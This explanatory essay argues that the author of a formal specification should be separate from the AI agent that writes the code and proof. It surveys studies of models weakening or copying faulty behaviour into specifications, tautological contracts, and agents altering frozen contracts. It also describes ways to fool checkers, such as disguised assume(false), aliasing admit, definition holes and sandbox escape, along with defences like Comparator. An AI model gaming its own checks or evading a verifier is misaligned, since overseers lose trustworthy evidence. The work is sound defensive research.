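# Separating who writes the specification from the AI that writes the code and proof

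## Specification, implementation and proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A test tries the program on some inputs, whereas a proof covers every input to which the specification applies. The practice is decades old, but it stayed mostly inside research projects because a proof could take specialists years to write. AI systems now write programs and proofs together, in large quantities. They can also write the specification, which lets them make their own task easier by requiring less of the program while still producing a valid proof.

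### The parts of a verified program

A verified program has three written parts. The specification formally states what the program must do. The implementation is the code that runs. The proof consists of lemmas, invariants and other annotations that a checking program, the verifier, uses to confirm that the implementation meets the specification.

A function's specification usually has a precondition, which states what must be true of the inputs when the function is called, and a postcondition, which relates the outputs to the inputs. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the keywords for these are `requires` and `ensures`. The introductory guide to Dafny gives a method that takes x and y and returns `more` = x + y and `less` = x − y, with the postcondition `less` < x < `more`. Dafny correctly rejects this method because y might be zero or negative. Adding the precondition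 0 < y lets the proof succeed, but Dafny must then be able to prove that y is positive wherever the method is called.

Loops need a further annotation, because a verifier cannot determine in advance how many times a loop will run. A loop invariant is a condition that holds when the loop begins and that every pass preserves. If the verifier confirms both, the condition must also hold when the loop ends, however many passes there were. Dafny separately requires a quantity that shrinks towards a bound with each pass, which rules out infinite loops.

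In Verus, a verifier for Rust, specifications and invariants are "ghost code", which does not appear in the compiled program, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). Anyone who wants to know what was proved therefore has to read the specification in the source code.

### One function, three specifications

Take a function that looks for a value x in an array a and returns its position, or −1 if x is not there. Positions count from 0, and r stands for the number that the function returns. The three specifications below accept any array and any x, so they differ only in their postconditions. They run from the loosest to the strictest (the letters do not follow that order):

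- Specification A: r = −1, or r is an index of the array and a[r] = x.
- Specification C: r is an index and a[r] = x, or r = −1 and no index holds x.
- Specification B: r is the first index that holds x, or r = −1 and no index holds x.

A few small inputs show how far apart they are.

| Array and x | A allows | C allows | B allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| [5, 5], x = 5 | −1, 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| [3, 5], x = 5 | −1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
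| [3, 4], x = 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A function that ignores its inputs and always returns −1 therefore meets A. Its result satisfies the first alternative in A for every array, so the verifier correctly accepts it. The guide to Dafny includes an exercise with nearly the same contract, except that it allows any negative number where A allows only −1, and hints that one statement is enough to satisfy it. The same function fails C on [5, 5], because C permits −1 only when x is absent.

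The fault in A is easy to overlook because all three specifications allow only −1 on an array without x, so a reviewer who tries A on such an array sees nothing wrong. A also prevents the function from returning the position of any element other than x, but it does not require the function to report x when x is there. B and C differ only when x occurs more than once, and the plain-English request does not settle which of them is right. C is enough unless the code calling the function depends on getting the first occurrence, which only B guarantees.

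Teaching material contains contracts of all three kinds. Course notes from the University of Iowa have a search contract like A, except that the array's length, rather than −1, means "not found". A second contract in the notes adds a condition that requires the first match, as B does. The survey *Loop invariants* (2012) uses the equivalent of C for arrays numbered from 1, with 0 meaning "not found". It also mentions a simpler postcondition, that the result is nonzero exactly when x is in the array, which doesn't require a nonzero result to be a position of x.

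Proving a real search correct takes more work than proving a program that always returns −1. Linear search starts with i = 0, compares a[i] with x, returns i on a match, and otherwise adds 1 to i. If i reaches the length of the array, it returns −1. The invariant is that i lies between 0 and the length, and that no index below i holds x. It holds at the start because i is 0 and there are no indices below it. If a pass does not return, a[i] differs from x, so the invariant still holds after i increases by 1. If the loop ends without a match, i equals the length, so no index holds x, which is the only case in which C permits −1. If the loop returns early, the invariant guarantees that no smaller index holds x, which is the extra condition in B.

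So linear search meets all three specifications, and checking it against A gives the same result as checking the function that always returns −1. The survey *Loop invariants* derives the invariant from the postcondition by replacing the upper end of the array with a variable in the clause about absence. A has no such clause, so proving that linear search meets A doesn't require this invariant.

The choice of specification also affects code that calls the function. When Dafny checks that code, it uses the function's contract and ignores the body. Under A, Dafny cannot infer from a return value of −1 whether x is in the array, even if the body is a correct linear search.

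### What a verifier establishes

Acceptance means that for every input satisfying the precondition, the output satisfies the postcondition. Dafny also checks automatically that no index is out of range, that nothing is divided by zero, and that the program terminates (except in loops the programmer has exempted). A function with no postcondition can still pass these checks, which can make a missing specification hard to notice. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier Dafny pipeline with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 model on a standard set of programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the samples, and 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. The example in the inherited prompt had none either, so the result is better evidence that "verified" code can lack a meaningful specification than that the model tends to omit postconditions.

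Rejection is harder to interpret, because Dafny and Verus hand their proof obligations to automatic solvers, which can fail to find a proof of a true statement. With proof assistants such as Lean, someone supplies the proof in detail, and a small program, the kernel, checks each step. According to *AUTOSPEC* (Li and Wang, 2026), proof assistants allow richer specifications than solver-based tools but are less automatic and require much more expertise and labour.

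Neither kind of tool can check whether the specification is the right one. According to the Lean reference manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement". *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes an AI agent that was writing code for SSH, the protocol for secure remote login, in a verifiable subset of the language Ada. The agent swapped two fields in the formula for the session keys. Every proof obligation passed and the opening handshake appeared to work, but the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Nobody had put the formula into the specification, so no obligation covered it.

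Even with the right specification, a proof's guarantee depends on its trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. This includes the verifier, the imported definitions and usually the compiler. Philipp used an ordinary unverified compiler, so a compiler bug could make the machine code violate properties that had been proved for the source code. The proof also assumed, without verifying it, that Philipp's routines for random numbers and network sockets met their stated contracts. The Lean manual lists assumptions that remain even after the strictest check it describes, including that Lean's logic is sound and that no human error was made in stating the theorem.

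A trusted base can be far smaller than the proof that depends on it. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the reference implementation of Signal, the encrypted messaging protocol. Their 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor model, which is still a lot to read. The proofs are about the machine code itself, so people have to trust the processor model but not the compiler.

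### How much of this AI can now write

Before AI, the proof took the most work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of the operating-system kernel seL4. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C, and verifying them took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about half a person-day per line of code.

F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, part of the handbook for the F* verification language, dates the change to late 2025. Agents, which are AI systems that run tools and revise their own work, have since written a verified garbage collector for the OCaml language and a verified implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures web connections. Each has more than 100,000 lines, including proofs, and yields C code that works with existing software. Larger totals followed in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger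 scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the volume.

Benchmarks show the same rise, though some tasks remain unsolved. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) verified 725 of the 782 tasks in DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs. On the 159 Rust programs that Li and Wang assembled, Claude Opus 5.5 proved 73.0% of the specifications, while the older Claude Opus 4.5 proved only 3.8%. Whole repositories were harder for the models of mid-2026. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) found that the best agent completed 27 of 43 repositories within 90 minutes each. It passed 87.3% of the individual specifications, but those it missed tended to depend on shared invariants that it never found.

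Line counts are a poor guide to what the proofs establish. Philipp's collection has 77,700 lines of code and 49,280 proof obligations, but for every post-quantum cipher and network protocol in it, the proofs mainly guarantee the absence of run-time errors. Only a few simpler components are proved to compute the right function. This fits Kleppmann's expectation that, as proofs become easy to produce, the hard part will be knowing whether the proved properties are the ones anybody cared about.

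### Who writes which part

The specification, the implementation and the proof can have different authors. The specification owner is the person, team or system with sole authority to write and change the specification. The proving agent is the AI system that writes the implementation and the proof.

In the simplest arrangement, one AI writes the specification, the code and the proof. Microsoft Research's *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026) describes agents that produced over 100,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs for about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures. The person directing them gave instructions in plain language and wrote none of the lines. In a much smaller example from F*'s *Getting Started*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a function to reverse a list and proved that reversing a list twice gives back the original, all for 33 cents. The function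 is correct, but the theorem would also hold for a function that returns the list unchanged. GitHub Next, which built *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype for proving agent-written code, calls this sort of proof "vibe verification". It says that a model that writes its own specification tends to settle on statements that verify but rule out almost nothing.

Alternatively, a person or team owns the specification and an AI does the rest. Ye and colleagues fix the specifications and let agents write the code and proofs. Li and Wang also supply the code, so the agent writes only the proofs. Owning a specification means having authority over it, which doesn't require writing it. AI agents drafted much of the material for the Vero benchmark, but human curators had to approve each stage before the next began. With the PDD Kit, a team agrees on its intent in plain language, two reviewers must approve it,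 and the parts that can be formalised become Verus specifications. The meaning can change in that translation.

Two or more AI systems can also split the work. Vempaty and colleagues built a pipeline of seven agents in which one writes the specification, another writes the implementation, and a third runs the loop of checking and repair. All seven use the same model, Claude Opus 4.7. In AlphaProof Code, an agent writes the specification under human guidance, and separate prover agents work against the approved version.

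In the remaining arrangement, several authors, human or AI, independently write a specification from the same request so that someone can compare the results before any code exists. Suppose one author writes A and another writes C. The two differ on the array [5, 5], where A allows −1 and C does not, so somebody has to decide which was meant. If both authors write A, comparing the specifications won't reveal any difference.

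## The argument for separate authorship

GitHub Next's complaint, that a model writing its own specification settles on statements that rule out almost nothing, describes one way of working. The reasoning behind it applies to any author, human or AI, who controls both sides of a proof. It has four premises:

1. A verifier checks only that the implementation and the specification fit each other.
2. A system that earns a reward for passing this check, and is free to choose both, can choose a pair that fits easily, whatever the user wanted.
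3. Fixing the specification beforehand removes that freedom.
4. The owner's specification is close enough to what the user wants that a program meeting it will do the job.

If all four premises hold, a proof against the owner's specification is good evidence that the program does what the user wants, and a proof against a specification the proving agent chose is much weaker evidence. Premise 1 and the "can" in premise 2 are matters of logic. Whether real systems choose the easy pair is an empirical question, and the other two premises depend on tools and people.

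### Why an easy pair always exists

Write P for the precondition, Q for the postcondition, and c(x) for the output of program c on input x. The verifier accepts c when it can prove that c terminates and that, for every x,

P(x) implies Q(x, c(x)).

This formula does not include what the user wanted. *claimcheck* (2026), which measures how faithfully formal specifications express plain-English requirements, illustrates this with Dafny examples in which every specification labelled as defective still passed verification.

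Now let Q be the statement "true". An implication with a true conclusion is true, so the formula holds for every precondition, input and terminating program, including an empty one. (A function that must return something can return a constant.) The verifier therefore accepts this Q with an empty program for any request, and the AI can produce the pair without knowing the request. If acceptance earns 1 and rejection earns 0, the empty program earns the maximum score. An honest attempt can't score higher, and it may score lower because its proof is harder to find.

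Other pairs of specification and program are also easy to prove. A precondition of "false" makes the specification vacuous, so every program meets it. A subtler choice is a postcondition Q that requires the output to equal whatever c computes. This specification is strong because it allows exactly one output for each input, so a reviewer looking for weak specifications would pass it. But it also copies the program's faults. For the search function that always returns −1, the postcondition would be r = −1, which is strict but doesn't require the function to search for anything.

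Once an owner fixes P and Q, the agent can vary only the program and its proof. The function that always returns −1 fails against specification C from the search example, though it still passes against A. Fixing the specification stops the agent from weakening it, but doesn't help if it was too weak to begin with, which is why the argument needs premise 4.

*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) formally defines the opposite arrangement. A system receives a plain-language requirement and a function signature, generates a specification from them, and then generates code from all three. The benchmark scores the result against a curated set of obligations that the specification should contain, and withholds the reference specification and reference program from the model. It needs this outside material because verifying the generated code against the generated specification would not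 show whether the specification was adequate.

### Who has made the argument, and who they think should write

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) made an early and much broader version of the argument in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which concerned AI systems acting in the world. They proposed that such a system should come with a safety specification, a mathematical model of its surroundings, and a verifier that produces a guarantee relating the specification to the model. The guarantee would not depend on how the AI was built or whether people could interpret it. They also warned that it is hard to formalise a task without leaving a substantial gap between the specification and the intent.

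Dalrymple and colleagues rank methods of producing a safety specification from Level 0, which has no specification, to Level 7, a specification that encodes everything people might want in every context. At Level 5, AI assembles the specification entirely from parts that people have audited. At Level 6, people write a comprehensive specification by hand. The levels reflect how much safety each method would bring if it succeeded, so the ranking doesn't imply that writing by hand is more likely to succeed. The developer doesn't necessarily own the specification in this scheme, since the acceptable level of risk should ideally come from collective deliberation.

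Kleppmann, writing in December 2025 about ordinary software, is less worried. A model that invents nonsense while writing a proof does no harm, because the checker rejects it and the model tries again. Kleppmann expects AI to help write specifications too, by translating between formal and natural language, and calls the loss of subtleties in translation a manageable risk. But the checker doesn't protect against mistranslation, because code may still verify against a mistranslated specification.

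*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026), a February essay by the creator of Lean, matches the four premises most closely. It describes a formal specification as a definition of "correct" that is independent of the AI that produced the code. But de Moura insists most firmly on separating the AI from the verifier. De Moura argues that a vendor supplying both would have a conflict of interest, so the verification platform should be open source and under no single company's control. In an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, de Moura added that Lean proofs can be exported to several checkers, two of which are already verified.

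In de Moura's scheme, the user and the AI can write the specification together, as a simple, slow program that is obviously correct. The AI then writes a fast version and proves the two equivalent. The essay says that a proof, unlike a test suite, cannot be gamed, which holds for a fixed specification. But an AI that can quietly change the simple program has the same freedom that premise 2 describes.

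Other writers disagree about whether people can or should keep writing the specification. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that, as developers stop reading generated code, formal specifications become the only scalable way to check that it matches their intent. It also looks forward to AI-assisted workflows that generate both the code and the specification and verify the code against the specification. *AuXSpec* (2026) goes further, arguing that writing specifications for a proof assistant takes so much expertise that producing formally correct code at scale will require automating specification as well. By contrast, *Asking the Right Question* (2026) suggests, while admitting uncertainty, that knowing what a person wants may be inseparable from being a person.

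These positions conflict less than they seem to. An owner need not write the formulas, so separate authorship allows an AI to write the specification, provided that the proving agent can't change it. The argument rules out letting a system choose the specification against which its own work will be checked.

### What models do when they can change the specification

*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that could edit both the contracts and the code, and had little reason to abuse that freedom. VeriFast verifies programs that manipulate memory, and it needs many annotations besides the contract. The study gave each model 303 C functions, each in three versions, and asked for everything needed to verify them. Reviewers then compared all 2,727 results with the originals by hand.

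The pre- and postconditions kept their meaning in 87% of cases and became stronger in another 5%. Fan and colleagues count both groups as preserved, for a total of 92%. The conditions became weaker in 4% of cases and changed in other ways in 3%, mostly through missing or duplicated text. Of the 116 weakened contracts, 114 came from inputs that described the intended behaviour only in English comments. That is about one in eight of those inputs, compared with 2 out of 1,818 where the model received a formal contract.

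The one-in-eight figure is uncertain because the reviewers often disagreed about what the English meant. The contrast is still large, and it supports giving the agent a formal specification even before anyone locks it. The study provides less evidence about premise 2 because its models were older, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and gained nothing by passing.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models 903 faulty C programs that people had written for programming contests. The models received each program with the original problem statement and had to write a specification, without being told about the fault. Because the program doesn't do what the problem asks, verification should succeed only if the specification is unfaithful. The models produced 1,730 specifications that the tools could parse,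 and the researchers classified them mainly by running test cases against them.

| What the specification did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the requirement, and the faulty program failed | 676 | 39% |
| Did not match the requirement, but the program failed anyway | 368 | 21% |
| Followed the program's fault, and the program passed | 111 | 6% |
| Was too weak to expose the fault, and the program passed | 74 | 4% |
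| Had no reliable classification; the program failed | 501 | 29% |

The verifier approved faulty code in 185 cases, or about 11%. The specifications did not usually describe the faulty behaviour, but they did so more often than they were too weak. With GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, specifications that described the faulty behaviour accounted for 27 of the 33 false approvals. The labels are approximate, since they agreed only moderately with human judgement on a sample.

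Specifications let faulty code through much more often for simple programs than for complicated ones. This happened with 60 of 210 specifications (29%) for programs without branches or loops, and 5 of 424 (1%) for programs with nested loops. The gap may reflect the difficulty of the proofs rather than more faithful descriptions of complicated programs. In the same set-up with correct programs, only 6 of 516 attempts on nested loops verified. Many specifications that copied a faulty loop would therefore have failed only because the proof was too hard, and better proving agents would remove that protection.

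Wang and colleagues also show why a specification that copies the code is more likely to verify. With correct programs, the models' specifications verified in 341 of 1,500 attempts when the models saw only the code, and in 277 when they also saw the requirement. One problem defined a growing rhombus step by step and asked how many cells it contained. Given the problem statement, GPT-5.5 wrote a step-by-step definition into the specification, and the verifier couldn't prove that it agreed with the program's formula, 2n(n−1) + 1. Given only the code, the model copied the formula into the postcondition, and the proof succeeded immediately. The first specification follows the problem more closely, but a process that keeps only specifications that verify would keep the second.

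Training and test data provide evidence of such a process. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EXVERUS*, wanted to test a proof-repair tool on Dafny2Verus, a collection of Dafny programs translated into Verus. They found that many of the tasks had tautological preconditions and postconditions that made them trivial to verify. A precondition that is always true does no harm by itself, because it only makes the program accept every input. A postcondition that is always true is the "true" case from the proof above. Yang and colleagues had a language model judge each task five times, with slightly different prompts, and kept the 67 tasks that a majority of the judgements approved. They don't report how many they rejected, so the audit shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

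### Mistakes, training pressure and gaming

One objection is that most of these faults are mistakes, so separate authorship guards against cheating that seldom happens. Much of the evidence does point to honest error. Fan and colleagues examined a sample of failed proofs and traced 94% of the errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of the verifier, such as its syntax and its treatment of memory. *Specula* (2026), which uses AI to write formal models of existing systems, reports that agents invent execution paths, oversimplify concurrency and fall back on models remembered from training. It lists reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the measure without accomplishing the task, as a separate problem. The missing postconditions that Vempaty and colleagues found also had an explanation other than cheating, since the example in the prompt had none.

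Deliberate gaming is a stronger charge, since it would mean the system knew a specification fell short of the request and chose it for that reason. None of these studies shows this. Yang and colleagues describe the tautologies as signs of reward hacking, but a tautological contract looks the same whether its author was careless, had learned that such contracts pass, or meant to cheat.

The argument also applies when the AI writes specifications in good faith. In an invented example, an AI writes 100 specifications, 10 of which are accidentally too weak. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so it completes proofs for 9 of those 10 but for only 30 of the other 90. The verifier accepts 39 results, and 9 of them, or 23%, have weak specifications. If the AI starts afresh after every failure until something passes, about 23% of finished tasks will have a weak specification, although only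 10% of the specifications it writes are weak. The effect will appear whenever weak specifications are easier to prove. Training on accepted results makes it worse, because the model then learns from a sample that over-represents its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning also directly favors weak specifications, because it rewards whatever passes.

Keeping the specification fixed prevents this selection, whatever its cause, because a failed proof no longer leads to an easier specification. It does not prevent the owner's mistakes. In Philipp's SSH example, a human owner who left the session-key formula out of the specification would have let through the same bug.

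### Learning from failed proofs

A more practical objection concerns premise 3. Specifications often improve when their author tries to prove something and fails, and an author who never sees the proofs cannot learn from those failures. De Moura argues that attempting a proof makes every assumption explicit, and that the wrong ones lead to obligations that nobody can prove. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) argues that code and specifications need to be designed together, because an unsuitable structure can make a verifier run out of time. Fan and colleagues add that banning all edits severely limits what AI can verify, since some programs need a stronger contract or a change to the code.

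One function in their study, which adds an item to the end of a linked list, shows the difficulty. Under a natural contract, the function takes a list without cycles and returns one. To rule out memory leaks, VeriFast also needs a statement about which blocks of memory belong to the list. An owner thinking only about lists would probably leave this statement out, and an agent that discovered the omission could not add the statement to a frozen specification.

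The proving agent may also notice requirements that the owner missed. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study in online banking, people reviewed the specifications while AI wrote the code, which nobody read line by line. The AI added correct lower-level invariants that the author had not stated. But once the specifications grew beyond a few pages, it sometimes silently dropped tasks or sections. An owner would want to accept such additions and reject such omissions, but can do so only if both are visible.

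An example from de Moura shows how a small edit to a specification can make a proof easier by weakening what it guarantees. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert the compression library zlib to Lean with minimal guidance. Claude proved that decompressing compressed data gives back the original if the data is smaller than one gibibyte (1,024³ bytes). The limit is not part of the compression format. Claude chose it because it was sufficient to complete the proof, and de Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed it. The limit is easy to see and may be harmless, but the theorem does not cover larger files. There is no sign that Claude added the limit with bad intent.

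A failed proof shows, at most, that the program and the specification disagree, not which of them should change. Wang and colleagues let models revise specifications over several rounds, using feedback from the verifier and a model acting as judge. With correct programs, the revisions raised GPT-5.5's successes from 110 to 166. With faulty programs, the two other models improved, but GPT-5.5's count of faithful specifications peaked after the first round and ended at 251, down from 256. The drop is small, but the researchers' explanation is plausible. They suggest that when the code is wrong, a failed proof may lead the model to change a good specification to match the code.

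The objection is a good reason to let specifications change, but not to let the proving agent change them. The agent can report the failed obligation and propose an amendment, and the owner, who knows what the program is for, can decide whether to accept it. In the linked-list case, the owner would add the statement about memory. In the zlib case, the owner would either accept a size limit or ask for a better proof. Freezing the specification between these decisions causes delays and takes the owner's attention. It also works only if technical controls prevent the agent from bypassing the freeze.

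### How much depends on the owner

A correct specification can help an AI agent substantially. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested whether formal specifications help agents fix reported problems in real software. Agents that wrote their own specification and verified their fix against it did no better than agents working without one. When given the benchmark's correct specification, agents resolved 94.0% to 96.2% of the issues, depending on the verification tool, compared with 85.0% without a specification.

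Part of the gain came from learning which functions needed attention. Agents given the correct specification still did 6.9 percentage points better on average than agents given only that information. The result doesn't suggest that the agents writing their own specifications were cheating. They had no more information than the unaided agents, and a specification based on the same understanding of the problem repeats any misunderstanding in it. A correct specification from outside gives an agent knowledge and also removes its freedom to write its own specification, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

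The benchmark's specifications are also better than most owners can expect, because its builders treat them as the ground truth. An ordinary owner has to work out what the program should do, and may freeze a specification as loose as A in the search example.

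## Keeping the AI from changing the specification

Telling an AI agent not to change the specification does not reliably prevent it from doing so. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models of several sizes Dafny programs with contracts that the models had to return unchanged. Before any further training, 10% to 45% of submissions, depending on the model, failed an automatic check for forbidden changes.

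Keeping the specification frozen requires a program that compares the specification the agent returns with the one the owner sent. The program must also reject proofs that assume what they should establish, because an agent that can assume "false" can prove any specification without changing it. The agent must not be able to alter the owner's copy or the comparison program.

### How Comparator checks a Lean proof

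Lean's developers built a tool called Comparator for this purpose, originally to judge AI entries in mathematics competitions. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, describes two files. The owner writes the Challenge file, which states the theorem with the placeholder `sorry` in place of the proof. The agent writes the Solution file, which states the same theorem and proves it. Comparator trusts everything in the Challenge file and nothing in the Solution file. A short configuration file lists the theorems to check and the axioms a proof may use, typically Lean's three standard ones.

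For the array search, an owner could define a predicate FirstMatch(a, x, r) that expresses specification B: r is the first index that holds x, or −1 if there is none. The theorem would say that FirstMatch(a, x, search(a, x)) holds for every a and x, where `search` is the function the agent has to write. Comparator would then take six steps:

1. It builds the Challenge in a sandbox, where the build can write only to the project's build folder and to system devices.
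2. It exports the compiled Challenge, in a second sandbox, to a format that it can parse safely.
3. It builds and exports the Solution in the same way.
4. It checks that every declaration used in the theorem's statement is the same in both files, including declarations used indirectly through other definitions.
5. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
6. It replays the whole Solution through the Lean kernel.

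The sandboxes are necessary because a Lean file can run programs while it compiles. The export step guards against another attack, which Comparator's developer, Henrik Böving, explained in *FRO's new verifier* (2025), a discussion started by Rute. Compiled Lean files contain memory addresses that Lean follows without checking them, so a malicious file could take over the process that loads it. Comparator reads only the exported version and never loads the compiled files.

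Suppose the agent cannot prove B and substitutes A, which a function that always returns −1 satisfies. If it rewrites the theorem to mention A, step 4 detects the changed statement and Comparator rejects the Solution. If it keeps the theorem word for word but redefines FirstMatch to mean A, a reviewer who compared only the theorems would miss the change. Step 4 also compares the definitions the theorems use, so Comparator still rejects the Solution. If the agent leaves B intact and puts `sorry` in place of a proof, step 5 catches it because Lean records `sorry` as an axiom, which is not on the permitted list.

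Step 4 compares the form of the statements, not their meaning, so it also rejects a logically equivalent rewording of B. This is a minor drawback when the agent has no reason to reword anything.

The replay in step 6 protects against tricks aimed at the parts of Lean outside the kernel. Rute lists several, including an option that skips the kernel check, code that inserts a fake theorem, and a crash timed so that the theorem never reaches the kernel. None of them works if the exported proof must later pass the kernel's check.

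### What Comparator assumes

The guarantee holds only if the tools are in place on the machine, the user does not have administrator privileges, and the Solution does not escape from the sandbox. Escape is a practical concern because the sandbox has a known weakness. The recommended command includes an extra restriction to guard against this weakness, which Reservoir says Linux 7.1 will fix.

Comparator also assumes that nobody has already compiled the Solution, or any other untrusted file, where it could have rewritten the Challenge. This doesn't fit the way people and agents work. When Rute (2025) asked other Lean users about the tool in *Does anyone use Comparator?*, Boris Alexeev, who uses AI on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, replied that he often works on parts of a solution file for a long time and has usually compiled it already. Rute suggested keeping the Challenge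 somewhere safe, such as an online repository, and running the final check on a fresh machine. Rute also thought such an attack was beyond the AI of December 2025, so a less careful check was still worth running. A year later, that is a weak reason to skip the fresh machine, which takes little effort to use.

Separate authorship depends most on the assumption that the owner controls the Challenge and everything it imports. Rute had hoped for a tool that would extract a short Challenge from a long AI-written proof, so people would only have to read the extract. Böving called this "an easy trap for correctness". If an agent writes A and the tool copies A into the Challenge, Comparator compares A with A and accepts. The extract reduces the reading, but somebody still has to decide whether it specifies the right thing.

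Rute later suggested a better method for proofs that arrive without a Challenge. Someone states the theorem independently of the solution, then tries to prove that statement using the existing proof. If the agent had proved only A, its proof would not be enough to prove the owner's B.

### When the owner leaves a definition blank

Some Challenges ask the solver to supply a definition as well as a proof. In Comparator, the blank left for the definition is called a "definition hole", and the documentation gives an example of how a solver can exploit one. The example leaves a statement called `ChallengeSolution` blank and asks for a proof that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is true exactly when `ChallengeSolution` is true. The intended answer is True or False, but the solver can fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself. The solver then only has to prove that the hypothesis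 is true exactly when it is true, which takes one step.

This answer has the right name and type and uses no forbidden axiom, so Comparator accepts it. Reservoir therefore says that another verifier, possibly a person, must always check solutions that fill in definitions.

Verified code raises the same problem, because the implementation is also a definition that the agent must fill in. In the array example, an agent could define search(a, x) as "the number r for which FirstMatch(a, x, r) holds", using the axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms. Once the agent proves that such a number exists, the theorem follows immediately. But the definition contains no method for finding r, so Lean cannot compile it into a program.

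Reservoir's *SafeVerify* describes an earlier tool that also compares an owner's file with a submission, and warns that the tool does not detect such definitions. The tool also misses the keyword `implemented_by`, which makes the compiled program run different code from the code the theorem describes. Users have to search the source text for these keywords themselves.

SafeVerify has another gap that an owner can close by writing the specification carefully. It lets the submission replace the body of any definition that depends on `sorry`, even indirectly. If FirstMatch mentioned the unfinished function `search` by name, it would depend on `sorry`, and SafeVerify's rules would allow the agent to replace B with A inside FirstMatch. Passing the result r to FirstMatch as an argument, as above, avoids this. Comparator instead requires the owner to list each blank definition by name.

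### If the kernel is wrong

A fault in the kernel can defeat all these checks, even if the specification is frozen. If the kernel accepts a proof of a false statement, an agent can use that statement to prove anything, including that a function which always returns −1 meets B. The Challenge and the Solution would still match, and no forbidden axiom would appear.

Comparator can reduce this risk by also running a second kernel, nanoda. A false proof would then have to get past both kernels, which it could still do if they shared a fault. When someone finds a fault in a kernel, earlier proofs may still be correct, but they are in doubt until someone rechecks them. Rechecking can be quick. Böving reported that checking one AI-era proof of an Erdős problem, along with the mathematical library it used, took 20 seconds on a single processor core.

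### Comparable checks for Dafny and Verus

Dafny and Verus programs usually keep the contract, code and proof in one file, and a model often rewrites the whole file to add a few annotations. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) gives an example in which a model that should only have added loop invariants also changed a variable's starting value from a + 1 to a. The paper's tool uses Dafny's parser to strip the annotations from the returned file and requires the rest to be identical to the original. According to the paper, earlier, improvised checkers missed some changes of this kind, and cheating had inflated previously reported success rates.

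*TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) uses two checks on Verus proofs about distributed systems. The first parses the owner's file and the returned file and requires their contracts, definitions and executable code to match. The second looks for new statements that Verus would accept without proof. An agent can disguise such statements, for instance by hiding `assume(false)` inside a macro or by importing the command `admit`, which accepts the current goal without proof, under the name `shh`. The second check permits assumptions already in the task, since an owner may need to assume facts about hardware or outside libraries.

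*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates Verus training data. The pipeline has rules on specification compatibility and extra assumptions, and a third rule against infinite loops. A program that never finishes never returns a wrong answer, so it meets any postcondition unless the verifier also requires it to terminate.

Comparator has an advantage over these tools in detecting assumptions. In Lean, unproved facts appear as axioms, so Comparator can allow a few axioms and reject the rest. A checker for Dafny or Verus needs a list of forbidden constructs, and any construct missing from the list gets through. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own check.

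The simplest way to protect the contract from changes is to never accept the agent's copy of it. When Strelbytska and colleagues compared eleven models, they took only the proof body from each and inserted it into their own copy of the file. The models could still have written an assumption inside the proof, so the second check remained necessary.

An agent working on a long proof needs more freedom than that, including the ability to save its progress in a repository. Strelbytska and colleagues therefore run the proving agent, an AI reviewer and a set of "gatekeeper" scripts under three separate Unix accounts. The agent can ask for its work to be merged into the main branch, but only the gatekeeper can merge it, and only after the automatic checks and the reviewer have accepted that version. The gatekeeper also signs a log of every verdict with a key the agent cannot read, so the agent cannot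 forge an approval.

### A reward that ranks integrity above verification

These checks block a bad submission after the agent makes it, but training can also affect how often the agent attempts one. Rute warned that training models against a weak checker would teach them to exploit it. A model whose proofs repeatedly failed the kernel check might learn to turn it off. Böving thought that Comparator was too slow for training, where a check should ideally take a second or less.

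In October 2026, Ma and colleagues published a reward for Dafny and for Nagini, a verifier for Python, with an integrity check built in. It scores each submission as follows, where each bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise:

s = Ω − 1.0 × [specification altered] − 3.0 × [proof check failed] + 2.0 × [verified, and both checks passed]

The last term of the paper's formula includes only the proof check, but the text and the logged scores show that altering the specification also loses the bonus.

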